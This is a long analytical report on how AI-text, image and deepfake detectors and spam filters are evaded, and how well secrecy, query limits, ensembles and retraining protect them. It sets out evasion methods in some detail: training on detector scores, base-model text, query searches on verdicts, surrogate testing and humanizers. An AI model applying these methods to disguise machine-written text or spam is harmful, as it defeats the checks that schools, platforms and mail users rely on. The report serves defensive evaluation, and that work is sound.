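Cost would be a modest obstacle to a full training run. Xu and colleagues put the list price of about 100,000 Pangram checks at $5,000, or 5 cents each. At that price, the 10,000 scores that were enough for Nicks and colleagues would cost $500, and the roughly 240,000 used to train StealthRL would cost $12,000. Few students would pay that much, but a company selling a humanizer could spread the cost over thousands of customers.

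The largest recent fall in Pangram's scores came from using base-model text rather than feedback. Masrour and colleagues had left base models out of their training data because people rarely use them and they write worse than chatbots. Xu and colleagues found that Pangram gave text from one base model a 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for text from the chatbot version of the same model. To exploit this, Dhingra and Pruthi had Claude assemble its answers largely from passages written by a base model. Pangram's average score fell to 24.5%, while quality fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

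The averages cover tasks with very different results. For short stories, Pangram's score fell from 100% to 6%, and a judge found 89% of the stories coherent. For health questions, it fell only to 66%, because the agent often couldn't find suitable base-model text and had to write more itself. The attack also lowered the quality score of these answers by about an eighth. A quarter of the test asked for answers based on a supplied document. Pangram's score on these was only 13% before the attack, because the answers borrowed heavily from the document.

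Pangram held up fairly well against the attackers who tried to learn from its scores, but badly against one who knew about a gap in its training data. Adding base-model text to that data might close the gap. Xu and colleagues leave open whether detectors can reliably tell such text from human writing, because base models learn to imitate human text directly.

### Images and video

Attackers who have a detector's weights can compute its gradients, which are most useful against image detectors because tiny changes to every pixel leave the picture looking the same. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a detector of AI-made images that had an AUROC of 0.95. They reduced the AUROC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

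Such tiny changes can disappear when a platform compresses a file. At a conference in January 2021, Shehzeen Hussain, Paarth Neekhara and colleagues presented a way around this for deepfake videos, as UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time* describes. Their method looks for a change δ that keeps the score low on average after many possible alterations T, such as resizing and compression:

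minimise E[p(T(x + δ))], with δ too small to notice

Here x is the face in one frame, and p is the detector's probability that it is fake. The attacker repeats this for every frame. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| What the attacker had | Uncompressed video | Compressed video |
|---|---|---|
| The complete detector | over 99% | 85% |
| Only its scores | 86% | 78% |

Access to the complete detector helped attackers, but its scores alone were nearly as useful, especially for compressed video. The researchers withheld their code to keep it from hostile users.

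The detectors and fakes in these results date from before 2021, so the percentages can't be applied to current ones. But anyone who downloads a neural detector can still get its gradients, which is what made these detectors weak. Quality limits attacks on text much more than attacks on images, because pushing a text attack too hard alters facts or makes the prose clumsy, while viewers can't see the changes to an image.

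### What evasion costs and what ordinary users do

The price of evading a detector depends on whether the attacker pays once or for every text. Nicks and colleagues' attack costs a few hundred dollars up front and almost nothing per text after that. Dhingra and Pruthi's attack needs no training but makes each text more expensive. At list prices, the cost of a short story rose from 6 cents to $1.70, and that of a health answer from 13 cents to $3.60, not counting the hardware to run the base model. The added cost is trivial for one admissions essay but would be prohibitively expensive for a spammer sending a million messages.

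Most people who want to pass a detector don't do either. Some ask a chatbot to reword the text, which can backfire. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors, had a small language model lightly rewrite ChatGPT's answers to make them less formal and formulaic. This could make them easier to detect, because the second model left traces of its own. But after another round of rewriting, some detectors caught fewer of the texts, and the worst affected fell from 99.5% to 67.5%.

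Others pay for a humanizer. In early 2025, Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and grouped them by quality, with eight in the top group, four in the middle and seven at the bottom. The worst tools invented citations, inserted strings of question marks or produced incomprehensible sentences. Even with tools in the top group, GPT-4o chose the unprocessed text over the rewritten version about three quarters of the time. Still, two of the four most popular writing assistants in OpenAI's store for customised chatbots were humanizers.

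Users can sometimes evade a detector by trial and error. In *Pangram AI detection software can be evaded*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, a user asked chatbots to imitate particular writers and checked the results with Pangram. Changing the phrases Pangram had marked as typical of AI raised one text's score to 100% AI. With a different chatbot, successive versions of a philosophical dialogue went from 63% AI to 20% and then to fully human. The user tried only a handful of texts and still thought Pangram very useful, but no longer trusted a "human" verdict.

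A commenter on the post said that a coding agent with access to Pangram could keep revising text until it passed. Dhingra and Pruthi's more careful test, which allowed 15 tries on a later version of the detector, found little sign that this works. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist who ran a larger trial, with 2,154 samples, was also "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram withstood attacks. The journalist worried most that people treat a detector's verdict as final when it should be one part of an investigation.

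Ordinary users could soon adopt the attacks that researchers have developed. Ranganath and Ramesh released their trained model, and Wang and colleagues put theirs online as a demonstration anyone can try, though both models were trained to beat older detectors.

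## Whether keeping a detector closed protects it

Attackers who train a model against a detector usually need either its weights or a large supply of its scores. An operator can withhold both by keeping the weights private and returning only verdicts, or can stop outsiders from using the detector entirely. Each restriction takes information away from attackers, but they can sometimes succeed without it.

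### Scores without weights

Hiding a detector's weights protects it very little if attackers can still get its scores. Nicks and colleagues trained a model that evaded Originality using only scores they bought. With enough scores, an attacker can even build a copy of the detector, as two security researchers did with a commercial mail filter.

In 2019, the email filter that Proofpoint sold to companies wrote scores into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that used these scores to train a copy of the scoring model. The copy gave them clues about how to write malicious emails that would score well. MITRE lists the attack, known as Proof Pudding, as *CVE-2019-20634* in a public catalogue of security flaws. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities,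 the researchers used what they learned to get emails past the live filter.

The copy removed much of the protection Proofpoint had gained from keeping the weights hidden. Its makers could query it as often as they liked without Proofpoint seeing. The original scores also came with ordinary mail, so a cap on test messages might not have stopped an attacker from collecting enough scores.

Neither AVID nor MITRE gives the share of emails that got through. Proofpoint explained in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly use the copied engine together with a second scoring service. An email that beats the engine might therefore still not be delivered, just as passing SpamAssassin wasn't enough for Cutwail's customers.

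### Verdicts without scores

Even if Proofpoint had kept the scores out of the headers, a spammer with a test account could still have seen which messages arrived. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many messages an attacker has to test this way to find one that passes the filter and is still close to what the attacker wants to send.

They start from the spammer's ideal message, xᵃ, and charge the spammer for every departure from it:

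a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in message x, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, can test any other message against the filter, and wants the passing message with the lowest a(x). Lowd and Meek consider the problem manageable if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the number of features might then multiply the number of queries by four or eight. If the growth were exponential, doubling the features would square the number of queries, which would soon make the search impractical.

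Their main results are for linear filters, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features. Suppose first that features can take any value, like average sentence length. The attacker changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must affect the verdict. The attacker then repeatedly halves the range of that feature's values in which the flip occurs, until they find a message that only just passes. Twenty queries narrow the range about a millionfold.

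From there, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips. If the verdict flips after a change of 2 units in one feature and 6 in another, the first has three times the weight. The attacker thus learns the relative weights without seeing a score. The easiest way to evade the detector is then to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the effort of changing it.

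Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so a spammer can't adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known fast method always works. But a spammer doesn't need to know this about every word. They can start from the passing message and bring it closer to the spam they want to send, repeatedly undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with one. When neither is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass.

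If a message passes with nine changes when four different ones would have been enough, the best of the four must help it pass more than the two weakest of the nine combined. The attacker can therefore still replace those two changes with that one.

Lowd and Meek ran a faster version of this search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. The table gives medians:

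| Words the spammer could change | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 English words | 23 changes, 261,000 queries | 10 changes, 119,000 queries |
| The 1,000 most common words | 34 changes, 25,000 queries | 12 changes, 10,000 queries |
| 1,000 random words | 31 changes, 23,000 queries | 12 changes, 9,000 queries |

The messages never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. A list of 1,000 random words did nearly as well as the full dictionary with less than a tenth of the queries, so the spammer didn't have to know which words the filter used. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not start because no change to words in the body of the message changed the filter's verdict.

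Thousands of queries are practical for a spammer with millions of messages to send, but far too many for a student with one essay. Lowd and Meek's guarantee also doesn't cover most current AI-content detectors, because they are neural networks, where a word's effect depends on the words around it. Some classifiers resist this kind of search altogether. In one of Lowd and Meek's examples, a filter passes exactly two messages, and an attacker who knows one can find the other only by luck or by trying an enormous number of possibilities.

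Attackers can also use verdicts to train a model, though this is slow at first. A common form of reinforcement learning, which *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* sets out, compares the rewards within a group of texts:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes a text more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the detector returns detailed scores, the scores within a group nearly always differ a little, so the model learns something from nearly every group. If the detector returns only verdicts, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. When it flags every text in a group, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

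If 1% of the model's texts pass at the start, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain a pass, so the attacker wastes more than nine tenths of the queries. Once 30% of texts pass, about 94% of groups contain both passes and flags. Hiding the scores therefore mainly slows the start of training, and an attacker may be able to skip that stage by first training against a surrogate detector.

### Attacking a detector without testing against it

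An attacker with no access to a detector depends on transfer. The best recent evidence on this comes from the yearly Voight-Kampff contest. PAN, which organises competitions in text forensics, runs it with ELOQUENT, which organises tests of language models (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026).

In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), some teams build detectors and others write AI texts meant to evade them. The evaders work from summaries of human texts and can't test their writing on the detectors they have to evade. They still know a good deal about those detectors, because registered participants can get the training data and the code of three baseline detectors is public. A university that trained a detector on its own private essays would give attackers less information.

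In 2024, every set of evasive texts fooled some detectors some of the time, but none consistently fooled the better ones. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaders did much better the next year. The most successful entry, which translated its text into Hindi and back, got past the detectors 62.5% of the time on average. The least successful, which had the model adopt a persona, averaged 8.1%.

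Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. Most scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the evaders' texts, where 1 is perfect, but the contest's best detector did well on them too. Across all the test material, it missed 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. It missed 42% of the texts that an automatic paraphraser had rewritten, but many of those contained long strings of spaces and punctuation. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of the human texts in the evaders' part of the test. At a 1% false positive rate, the typical detector would have missed even more AI texts.

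The 2026 contest included SHADE, the system described in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*. Training raised its pass rate against a surrogate from 1.5% to 98.5%. Its makers built the surrogate by training a smaller model with the 2025 winner's recipe, then used the surrogate to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. SHADE reached 98.5% partly because it could write up to ten versions of each of the 66 texts and check them with the surrogate. With one try per text, 39 passed (59.1%). The average text also shrank from 551 words to 374, and the texts used a narrower vocabulary and repeated more phrases.

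SHADE's two entries came only sixth and seventh against the unseen detectors. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that their own team took the first five places:

| Rank | Entry | Mean score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Galat and Rizoiu's best entry | 0.144 |
| 2 to 5 | Their other entries | 0.164 to 0.308 |
| 6 | SHADE, with the whole model retrained | 0.320 |
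| 7 | SHADE, with only a small add-on trained | 0.338 |
| 10 | Last of the top ten | 0.926 |

The score measures how closely a team's texts resembled human originals in the official evaluation. It isn't a pass rate, so we can't subtract it from SHADE's 98.5% to find out how much evasion was lost.

Galat and Rizoiu didn't train a model to write their texts. For their best entry, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write in various literary styles, scored the results with eight surrogates, and for each topic chose the style whose worst score was lowest. One style passed a surrogate trained on evasive texts 84.6% of the time, but passed three surrogates trained only on the contest's 2025 data 19% of the time on average. Another passed those three 93% of the time but never passed the one trained on evasive texts. An attacker who tested against only one kind of detector could easily have chosen a style that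 failed against the other.

Keeping a detector's training data secret therefore makes evasion harder. An entry whose name matches the style with the 84.6% pass rate came only ninth in the contest. But attackers can partly overcome this secrecy by testing on varied surrogates. Galat and Rizoiu found one style that passed the surrogate trained on evasive texts 65% of the time and the other three surrogates at least 97% of the time, and their winning entry relied heavily on it. The entry may also have succeeded partly because it used Claude, a far more capable writer than SHADE's small model.

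Some detectors fail even when the attacker doesn't use a surrogate detector. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Google's Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers to everyday questions, each time giving it a writing sample from one of 55 named authors. The median score from QuillBot's commercial detector fell from 100% to 0%, and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. Of the 699 answers that scored at least 50% before the rewrite, 71% scored below 10% afterward. Gemini rewrote each answer only once and didn't use the detector's scores, so cutting off access to QuillBot wouldn't have prevented the drop.

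The study has serious limits, which Ameen and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't compare these rewrites with ones made without an author's sample, so the samples may have made little difference. They also didn't check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Rewriting raised the median length from 92 words to 428 and turned many short answers into essays. Some rewrites copied phrases from the human sample, and these tended to score lower, though rewrites with little copying averaged only 15.2%. The results cover one detector and one rewriting system, whose version the researchers didn't record.

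How well secrecy protects a detector from attackers with no access to it depends mostly on the detector. Attackers who had practised only on open detectors did well against Originality but not against GPTZero or Pangram. Secrecy protects a detector best if it is already strong and works differently from the ones attackers can practise on.

### Query limits, coarse outputs and monitoring

Companies that sell detection can't cut off access completely, so they have to make probing harder. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI security threats, lists query limits and less informative outputs among the defences against copying a model.

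A query limit works well against one person with one account. Suppose a service allows 50 checks a day per account. Collecting the 10,000 scores that were enough for Nicks and colleagues would take 200 days, and the roughly 240,000 used to train StealthRL would take 13 years. With 100 accounts, these times fall to two days and seven weeks. Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that attackers can run their queries in parallel. The service also can't apply a limit this low to every account, because a university may need to check 20,000 essays a term. An attacker with access to that university's account could collect 10,000 scores without going over its limit.

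Coarse outputs, such as verdicts or rounded scores, force attackers to make more queries, but attackers can still learn from them. An operator could also add random noise to the scores, but an attacker can often average it out by testing many similar texts. Lowd and Meek left open how well their search would work with noise. Noise is also unfair to honest writers whose scores are near the threshold, because their verdicts would partly depend on luck.

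Monitoring works best against crude searches. Lowd and Meek's method submits thousands of messages that differ by only one to three words, a pattern that software could easily detect. But honest students also check several drafts of an essay, so an operator who blocks every customer with near-identical submissions will block some students too. Training runs are harder to spot because they can use thousands of unrelated texts. If the attacker spreads these over several accounts, each account may look like a busy school's.

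A humanizer company can get around all three defences more easily than its customers can. It can pay for many accounts, and its customers steadily supply real documents to test. Split among 10,000 customers, the $12,000 cost of detector scores for a training run like StealthRL's comes to $1.20 each. Limits that stop individual students from probing a detector may therefore do little once a humanizer company has probed it for them.

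### Checking vendors' claims and contesting scores

Restricting access also makes it harder to check how accurate a detector is. The detectors from 24 teams in the 2025 contest had false positive rates ranging from 0.5% to 100%, so a buyer can't assume that a detector rarely makes false accusations. A few hundred queries can reveal a serious bias, but confirming a very low error rate takes far more. Pangram's reported false positive rate of 0.004% amounts to one false flag in 25,000 human texts. If that rate is correct, an auditor who checked 100,000 human texts would expect about four false flags, and the check would cost $5,000 at list price. A query limit strict enough to stop a training run would also stop an audit of this size.

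PAN's contest suggests a way around this problem. Teams submit their detectors as complete programs, and the organisers run these without internet access on hidden test texts. Companies could give their detectors to an independent tester on similar terms. Buyers would then have error rates measured by someone other than the vendor, without attackers getting the weights or a stream of scores.

Published error rates are less help to someone contesting a particular accusation. If a university flags a student's essay with an open detector, an expert can run the same version on that essay and on her earlier work. If the detector also flags essays she wrote before ChatGPT existed, that is strong evidence in her favour. She can try the same with a paid service, but the company may have updated the detector since the accusation. If the service gives only a verdict, she can't tell whether the essay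 was barely over the threshold. If the detector is completely private, she can't test it unless the university lets an independent expert do so.

Secrecy can also hurt honest writers before anyone accuses them, because they may change their writing based on wrong guesses about the detector. Ghalme and colleagues measured this kind of harm in lending. These problems matter much less when an institution uses a private detector only to estimate how common AI writing is, since nobody has to answer for an individual score. A university that wants to use a detector's results as evidence against students should give them some way to test it, even if this makes evasion easier.

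### How much effort secrecy adds

The amount of protection varies with what the operator withholds:

| What attackers can see | What evasion takes | How much protection this gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, but not weights | Roughly 10,000 to 240,000 scores, or about $500 to $12,000 at Pangram's list price | Enough to deter most individuals, but only days or weeks of delay for a humanizer company |
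| Verdicts only | Typically 9,000 to 261,000 queries for Lowd and Meek's linear filters; unknown for current neural detectors | Probably a much slower start to training, unless the attacker begins with a surrogate |
| Nothing | Surrogates similar enough to the hidden detector | Almost none for a weak detector, but possibly years for a strong and unusual one |

Keeping a detector closed could plausibly protect it for years only if it checks few texts. Suppose a university department checks 5,000 essays a year with a private detector, and students can work out every verdict from who gets accused. Even if they pooled all their results, they would need nearly two years to gather the 9,000 verdicts that Lowd and Meek's easiest search typically needed. If the department switched to a popular commercial detector, a humanizer company could buy that many in an afternoon.

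## Whether ensembles and frequent retraining hold up better

A humanizer company that can buy thousands of verdicts may well get past a single detector that never changes. The detector's operator can require a text to pass several detectors, which helps only if they fail on different texts. The operator can also replace the detector before attackers catch up, but this helps only if the operator can keep finding out what it misses.

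### What several detectors can add

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors into one verdict. Suppose five detectors each catch 30% of a humanizer's texts, and the operator flags a text if any of the five does. If the detectors miss texts independently, a text passes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the ensemble catches 83%. If they all miss the same texts, the ensemble catches 30%, the same as one detector alone.

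An ensemble loses much of its advantage when its detectors miss some of the same texts. Suppose half of the AI-written texts are disguised so well that no detector catches them, and each detector independently catches 60% of the other half. Each detector then catches 30% overall, and five together catch about 49%. Adding a hundred more couldn't raise this above 50%.

False positives also add up. If five detectors each have a 1% FPR and err independently, an ensemble that flags a text when any of them does will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, of human texts. A school that checks 1,000 human essays would wrongly flag about 49, compared with about 10 using a single detector. To bring the ensemble back to 1%, the operator would have to set each detector to an FPR of about 0.2%, where it catches less AI text.

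The operator could instead require three of the five to agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, this would wrongly flag only about one human text in 100,000, but it would catch just 16% of the humanized texts, about half as many as one detector alone. To catch more, the operator could lower the thresholds until each detector flagged about 10% of human texts, and the ensemble would still flag only about 1% of them. But this works only if the detectors make mistakes on different people, and all five may wrongly flag a second-language writer whose prose is predictable.

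Two detectors may fail on different texts in ordinary use, but attackers try to make them fail on the same ones. An attacker can look for texts that pass both, or train a model against their average score.

### How far real detectors agree

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured agreement between Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. They collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each. They scored all the texts, put them through the commercial humanizer Undetectable AI, and scored them again. The table gives the results for papers from 2023 to 2025:

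| | Before humanizing | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| AI versions that Pangram caught | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| AI versions that GPTZero caught | 61.6% | 3.9% |
| Agreement on ranking (Spearman correlation) | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Agreement on verdicts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Both measures of agreement are 1 when two detectors agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

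Before the texts were humanized, GPTZero would have added very little to Pangram. The flag rates and the kappa imply that Pangram also flagged about 97% of the texts that GPTZero flagged. Counting a text as flagged when either detector flagged it would have raised the share of all texts flagged, originals included, from 69% with Pangram alone to about 70%.

The detectors agreed less after humanizing, and their errors overlapped less, but they caught too few AI texts for an ensemble to help much. Two detectors that catch 3.4% and 3.9% of AI texts can't catch more than 7.3% together, even if they never flag the same text.

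Karr and colleagues also tried GPT-5 Nano as a judge. It still flagged about 80% of the humanized versions, so adding it to the ensemble would have restored most of the lost detection. But it also flagged 47% of the unaltered abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots existed. An ensemble that flagged everything GPT-5 Nano did would have wrongly flagged those abstracts too.

These results cover one humanizer, one kind of text and a fixed threshold of 0.5 for both commercial detectors. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. They also didn't train the humanizer against either detector, though its maker may have. Undetectable AI offers a refund when a detector flags its output, so it has a financial reason to test against popular detectors.

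A single detector of a different kind may help more than several similar ones. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had an open 12-billion-parameter humanizer rewrite AI versions of 92 passages from US federal agencies. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the human originals:

| Detector | Humanized texts caught |
|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 19.6% |
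| Binoculars | 8.2% |
| RADAR | 5.2% |
| Jev | 56.5% |

Jev is a general-purpose model that chooses between options, and the researchers simply asked it whether a human or an AI had written the text. Together, the other four detectors would catch at most 53% of AI texts, even if no two of them caught the same one, and could wrongly flag up to 20% of human texts. Jev alone caught more than 53% at a 5% false positive rate.

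Jev isn't ready to use without adjustment, since it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI at a threshold of 0.5. Its advantage may also shrink if people start using it as a detector, because humanizer companies would have a reason to train against it.

Ensembles also cost more than single detectors. At the 2025 prices that Jabarian and Imas report, checking an average passage cost 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.1 cents with Originality and 5.7 cents with GPTZero. Using all three would cost about 12 cents, more than five times as much as Pangram alone.

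### Detectors that measure different things

The best evidence for a carefully chosen ensemble comes from Rivera Soto and colleagues, who trained language models against Fast-DetectGPT. This also cut the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.66 to 0.34, although the training hadn't used its scores. Both detectors measure how predictable the words are, so one attack defeated both. StyleDetect measures writing style, and its AUROC barely changed. Even when the researchers trained the models directly against StyleDetect, its AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

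TinyStyler, a small model that rewrites text in another person's style, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92, because the rewriting left statistical traces of its own. An attacker who used TinyStyler to get past StyleDetect would therefore have been easier for Binoculars to catch.

Rivera Soto and colleagues' own rewriting model, which evaded all nine detectors on single documents, dealt with both problems. They first trained it to turn AI paraphrases of people's writing back into the originals, using other samples by the same author as a guide. They then had it produce 20 versions of each text and trained it further to prefer the version that their purpose-built detector scored as most human. In use, it rewrote each AI text three times in a row.

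An ensemble of those nine would therefore have had little useful signal to combine on a single document. But the defender in this test couldn't adapt to the attack, since none of StyleDetect's 100 samples of machine writing came from it. A defender with 100 of the attack's rewrites might have done better, so the result shows the limits of an ensemble more clearly than those of retraining.

### Attacks on a whole ensemble

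Researchers had already found this weakness in defences for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three ensembles of defences against images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Two ensembles combined defences designed to work together, and the third combined three independent detectors. The attacker knew exactly how each defence worked.

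One of the ensembles, feature squeezing, classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. If the answers differ too much, it treats the image as an attack. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who didn't know about the defence. He et al. looked for altered images that stayed misclassified after squeezing. Reducing the colours to black and white forced them to make larger changes, with an average distortion of 3.86 instead of 1.38, but the attack still succeeded on every digit. The full ensemble was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

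An attacker could bypass an ensemble of three independent detectors with only slightly more distortion than it took to beat the strongest of the three. He et al. also found that images altered to fool one defence often fooled others, which may explain why adding defences helped so little.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues that combining two or three weak defences is not enough, but that a larger, more varied set can work better because some defences stop attacks that others miss. This is plausible when different attacks beat different defences, but an attacker who targets the whole set can look for changes that beat them all. The paper's experiments used small images and didn't involve AI-made content.

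Results for text mostly support He and colleagues. Ranganath and Ramesh trained StealthRL against two detectors together, and it also evaded two others not used in training. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* reports that using one detector's scores to choose paraphrases lowered the detection rates of all the other detectors tested.

The way an ensemble combines its scores can add another weakness. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) combined Binoculars, a RoBERTa classifier and a set of simple text measurements, and trained another model to turn their outputs into a verdict. Every combination that included Binoculars lost much of its accuracy on paraphrased text. The detectors that were best on unparaphrased AI text did worst under paraphrasing. A combining model trained on unparaphrased text will probably rely most on those detectors, and so fail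 when they do.

### How often an operator would have to retrain

Retraining doesn't require a detector that attackers can never beat, only one that stays useful until the next update. A simple model illustrates how much the timing matters. Suppose a new detector catches a share d of attacked text, and attackers gradually push this down towards a floor f. After t weeks, it catches

D(t) = f + (d − f) × e^(−t/τ)

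where τ is the time it takes attackers to remove about 63% of the detector's advantage over the floor. If the operator retrains every T weeks and each update restores the full catch rate, the average over time is

f + (d − f) × (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

With d = 90%, f = 20% and τ = 4 weeks, this gives:

| Time between updates | Average catch rate | Catch rate just before the next update |
|---|---|---|
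| 1 week | 82% | 75% |
| 2 weeks | 75% | 62% |
| 4 weeks | 64% | 46% |
| 12 weeks | 42% | 23% |

These numbers are invented, and only the ratio of the update interval T to the attackers' adaptation time τ matters. If attackers took a year to do what takes them four weeks in this example, updating every 12 weeks would average about 82%. If they took a week, even weekly updates would average 64%. Spam filtering has examples of both speeds. One SpamAssassin rule still worked after a year, while spammers adapted to Hotmail's filters within a week.

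Pangram's releases give an idea of how often a commercial detector changes. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) announced that version on 27 February 2026 as an incremental improvement in catching AI text. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 about 11 weeks later, on 13 May, and two small updates followed within a week. Version 4 was out by August, and a detection report reproduced in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) shows version 4.1 in use on 7 November. With the invented values above, an 11-week interval would give an average catch rate of about 44%. This is not an estimate of Pangram's actual catch rate, because these sources contain no measurements of how quickly attackers make its detectors less effective.

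The model also makes retraining look easier than it is. It assumes that each update restores the full 90% without flagging more human writing, and that every user gets the update immediately. In practice, the operator has to notice the attack and collect examples of it before retraining.

A detector's performance may also drop suddenly rather than decline smoothly. It could catch nearly everything until one humanizer company finds a way past it, then miss most of that company's output. The company can reuse its training system against each new detector, and Nicks and colleagues needed only a few hours for one run. But ordinary users may keep using old humanizers long after an update catches them, just as many spammers kept using tricks that SpamAssassin already detected.

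### How updated detectors have performed

Operators can retrain a detector on the output of the tools it misses. Masrour and colleagues did this in early 2025 with eight of the better humanizers and paraphrasers. They bought a month's basic subscription where necessary and processed both human and AI texts. This material made up only 0.68% of the training data, so they repeated it 18 times. The table compares the detectors trained without and with it:

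| Training data | Humanized AI text caught, default threshold | Human essays wrongly flagged, default threshold | Humanized AI text caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without humanized text | 73.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| With humanized text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

Much of the detector's apparent improvement from retraining at the default threshold came from flagging text more readily. At that threshold, a school checking 9,000 human-written essays would make about 306 false accusations with the retrained detector, compared with 24 with the old one. When both detectors were set to a 5% false positive rate, retraining raised the share of humanized texts caught from 95.7% to 98.3%, a much smaller improvement than at the default threshold.

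Masrour (2025), in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers*, announced in January that the company had released a model that caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. Later that year, Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram and other detectors independently. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, along with matching texts from four AI models. They then ran the AI texts through the humanizer StealthGPT. Separately, they set each detector's threshold to keep the FPR on the human passages within a 0.5% cap:

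| Detector | StealthGPT text missed | Plain AI text missed under the 0.5% FPR cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 5% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Originality | 2% to 21% | 0.8% to 23% |
| GPTZero | 26% to 77% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 15% to 95% | over 99% |

The ranges cover different AI models and, for StealthGPT, different kinds of text. GPTZero missed 100% because it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a looser cap of 1%, it missed at most 3% of plain AI text.

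Pangram therefore largely withstood a humanizer and met a strict cap on false positives, but in separate tests. Jabarian and Imas applied the cap when testing plain AI text, not when testing StealthGPT's output. The cap allowed only about ten false positives among the 1,992 passages, and they chose the thresholds on those same passages. They used StealthGPT's standard service and didn't train it against Pangram.

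Results for Undetectable AI have varied much more. In August 2025, Pangram reported catching 90.3% of the tool's output. Karr and colleagues later found that Pangram 3.2 caught under 4%. In October 2026, Undetectable AI was the least successful of 11 humanizers on a public leaderboard that Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed. Seven commercial detectors gave its texts an average human probability of 0.13.

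These figures could reflect the humanizer and the detectors taking turns to improve, or differences in the texts, settings and detectors used in the tests. Either way, a catch rate from one month and one kind of writing is a poor guide to the rate in another month or on another kind of writing. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claim that version 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. Buyers should ask which versions of those humanizers Pangram tested and on what kinds of text.

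Most of the other humanizers on the October leaderboard did much better than Undetectable AI, although one, Rehumanize, had an average human probability of only 0.18. The average across all 11 was about 0.67, and the best, WriteHuman, reached 0.96. But evasion often damaged the content. WriteHuman changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 13 of the 20 documents that contained any. It altered 13 of the 56 numbers.

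The researchers in these humanizer tests did not train an attack against the updated detector. Masrour and colleagues' attack with GPT-4o came closest, but it learned from a fixed set of examples, and Dhingra and Pruthi's agent involved no training at all. Indicator's journalist found a weakness in Pangram by hand and used it to get 86% of 588 AI samples labeled as human. An updated detector can resist many existing humanizers and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. It remains unknown how well the strongest detectors would withstand an attack trained on tens of thousands of their scores.

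### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer can also build the attacker into the training. RADAR, a detector published in 2023, learned alongside a paraphraser that was trying to fool it. The general aim of this approach is to find detector settings θ that minimise the damage from the worst available rewrite:

min over θ of E[ max over g in G of loss(θ, g(x)) ]

Here x is a text, g is a rewriter, and G is the set of rewriters that training can produce. The detector learns to handle attackers in G, but an outside attacker with a better language model or an unfamiliar style may not resemble any of them.

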